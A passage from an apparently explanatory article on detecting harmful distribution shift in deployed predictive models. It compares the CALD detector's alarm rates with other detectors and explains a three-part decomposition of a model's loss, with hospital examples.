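| Adult (income) | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
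| Amazon reviews | −1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables (income) | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA (photographs) | −4.5 | 73% | 3% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | −7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (photographs) | −12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
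| PACS (photographs to drawings) | −27.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype (forest types) | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

On six of the seven harmful shifts, the better of CALD's two versions raised an alarm at least 99% of the time, but a hospital has to choose one version in advance. With TabPFN, CALD missed most of the harmful batches on Camelyon17 and Waterbirds, where the shift affects particular subgroups. The paper suggests that TabPFN's decoder, about a tenth the size of TabICL's, is too small to pick up such subtle changes.

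False alarms are the bigger weakness. Averaged over the seven benign shifts, the alarm rate was 53% with TabPFN and 43% with TabICL. Some of these alarms would be useful, since a hospital may well want to know about a drop of 4.4 points. The alarms on the diabetes data are harder to justify because accuracy rose.

The paper concludes that none of the 15 other detectors it tested matches CALD's trade-off between harmful and benign shifts, but averages over its results support a weaker claim. One of the simplest detectors, which checks only the model's confidence in its top prediction, raised alarms on 95% of harmful batches, the same as CALD with TabICL, and on 55% of benign ones, compared with CALD's 43%. GradOrth did about as well as CALD with TabPFN on harmful shifts (76% against 77%) and better on benign ones, with fewer alarms (36% against 53%). CALD also had some advantage because the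 researchers chose its learning rate for each dataset using data from the known shift, though they report that a fixed learning rate detects shifts about as well on average.

When nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most $0.05+1/51$, or about 7% per batch, provided the hospital fixes all settings in advance. A hospital with 50 admissions a day would fill a batch of 128 in under three days. Even at 5% per batch, it should expect about seven false alarms a year.

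### Why an alarm can't separate harm from novelty

The false alarms on benign shifts are partly unavoidable. Write $p$ and $q$ for the frequencies of cases in training and deployment. As long as the shift brings no kind of case that was absent from training, the increase in the error rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}-1\right)\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model is wrong}\}\right]$$

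Only cases that the model gets wrong contribute to this sum, but a detector that measures how much the inputs have changed also responds to changes among cases that the model gets right.

Suppose a model errs on 2% of patients in their twenties, 30% of those in their nineties and 8% of everyone else. The youngest and oldest groups each make up 10% of patients, so total error is 9.6%. If the youngest group grows to 30% and the middle group shrinks to 60%, error falls to 8.4%. If the oldest group grows to 30% instead, error rises to 14.0%, even though the inputs have changed by the same amount. Similarly, the new cases in the Adult data were all women, and their outcomes were easier to predict because fewer women in those data have high incomes.

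If the hospital knows from old outcomes that its model does badly on patients in their nineties, it can predict the harm by reweighting the old errors, much as Ulichney and Coston do. But this works only if the inputs are familiar and their relation to the outcome hasn't changed. Two deployments can have identical inputs and different outcomes, as in the pair that Jhawar and Wang constructed, and a detector that uses only inputs must give the same result for both. *When to Trust a PFN* proposes adding a second signal, the fall in the model's average confidence, and raising an alarm only if both signals agree. That can remove some false alarms, but it could also suppress the alarm when a model is wrong but its confidence stays high.

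CALD's stated scope excludes pure label shift, concept shift, classes absent from training, deliberately misleading inputs and engineering errors. Concept shift is the most serious omission for a hospital. CALD cannot detect a new measurement policy that changes what a record means without changing its contents, as with the patients marked "for observation". A policy that changes the mask may trigger an alarm, but the alarm won't show whether the predictions have become worse.

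The hospital can settle that question with outcomes for relatively few patients. With 200, it would detect a rise in error from 10% to 18% more than nine times in ten, with about a 5% risk of a false alarm. It should also run the pooled model on the same patients to see whether adapting still helps.

### Finding the cause of a loss

Once outcomes confirm that a model has got worse, the hospital needs to know what to repair. The method that Cai and colleagues developed, which splits a loss into three parts, needs enough outcomes from deployment to evaluate a model but not enough to train one. The difficulty is that one can compare the old and new relations between inputs and outcome only on inputs that occur in both settings. The method therefore goes through a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to those inputs:

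$$R_Q-R_P=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P(x)]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P(x)]}_{\text{more of the harder familiar cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(x)-R_P(x)]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(x)]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(x)]}_{\text{rare or unseen cases}}$$

$R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are the model's expected losses on input $x$ in training and deployment.

No data come directly from $S$, but the developer can simulate them by reweighting the old and new cases. A classifier trained on equal numbers of each estimates the probability $\pi(x)$ that a case is new. Each old case then gets a weight proportional to $\pi(x)$, and each new case a weight proportional to $1-\pi(x)$, so a case counts more if it could easily have come from the other dataset.

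Suppose group B grows from 10% to 50% of patients while the model's error on B rises from 20% to 35%. Its error on group A stays at 5%, so total error rises from 6.5% to 20%. The classifier gives a patient from A a 36% chance of coming from the new data and a patient from B an 83% chance. After reweighting, B makes up 21% of both datasets. Of the 13.5-point increase in error, the method attributes 1.6 points to a larger share of harder but familiar cases, 3.1 to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and 8.8 to cases that were rare in the old data.

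Half of the new patients are in B and their error rose by 15 points, so the changed relation adds 7.5 points to the overall error in deployment. The method reports only 3.1 because it measures this effect on the shared mix, where B is much smaller, and counts the rest in the part for rare cases. When a group has grown a lot, a hospital should therefore also check the error within that group.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on shifts whose cause they knew. When a model that predicts employment was trained only on people aged 25 or under, the method attributed most of its loss on the general population to rare or unseen cases. Adding people of all ages to the training data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely had too many young people, the method attributed more of the loss to familiar but harder cases, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise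 accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The method can also explain why a repair fails. Cai and colleagues applied it to a satellite-image network trained to make its internal features look alike in old and new data. The loss from changed features shrank, but the loss from a changed relation between features and outcome grew, and the network did no better overall than an ordinary one.

For the model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, the method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. The researchers had created that change by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same inputs had different chances of being employed in the two states. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data alone raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.
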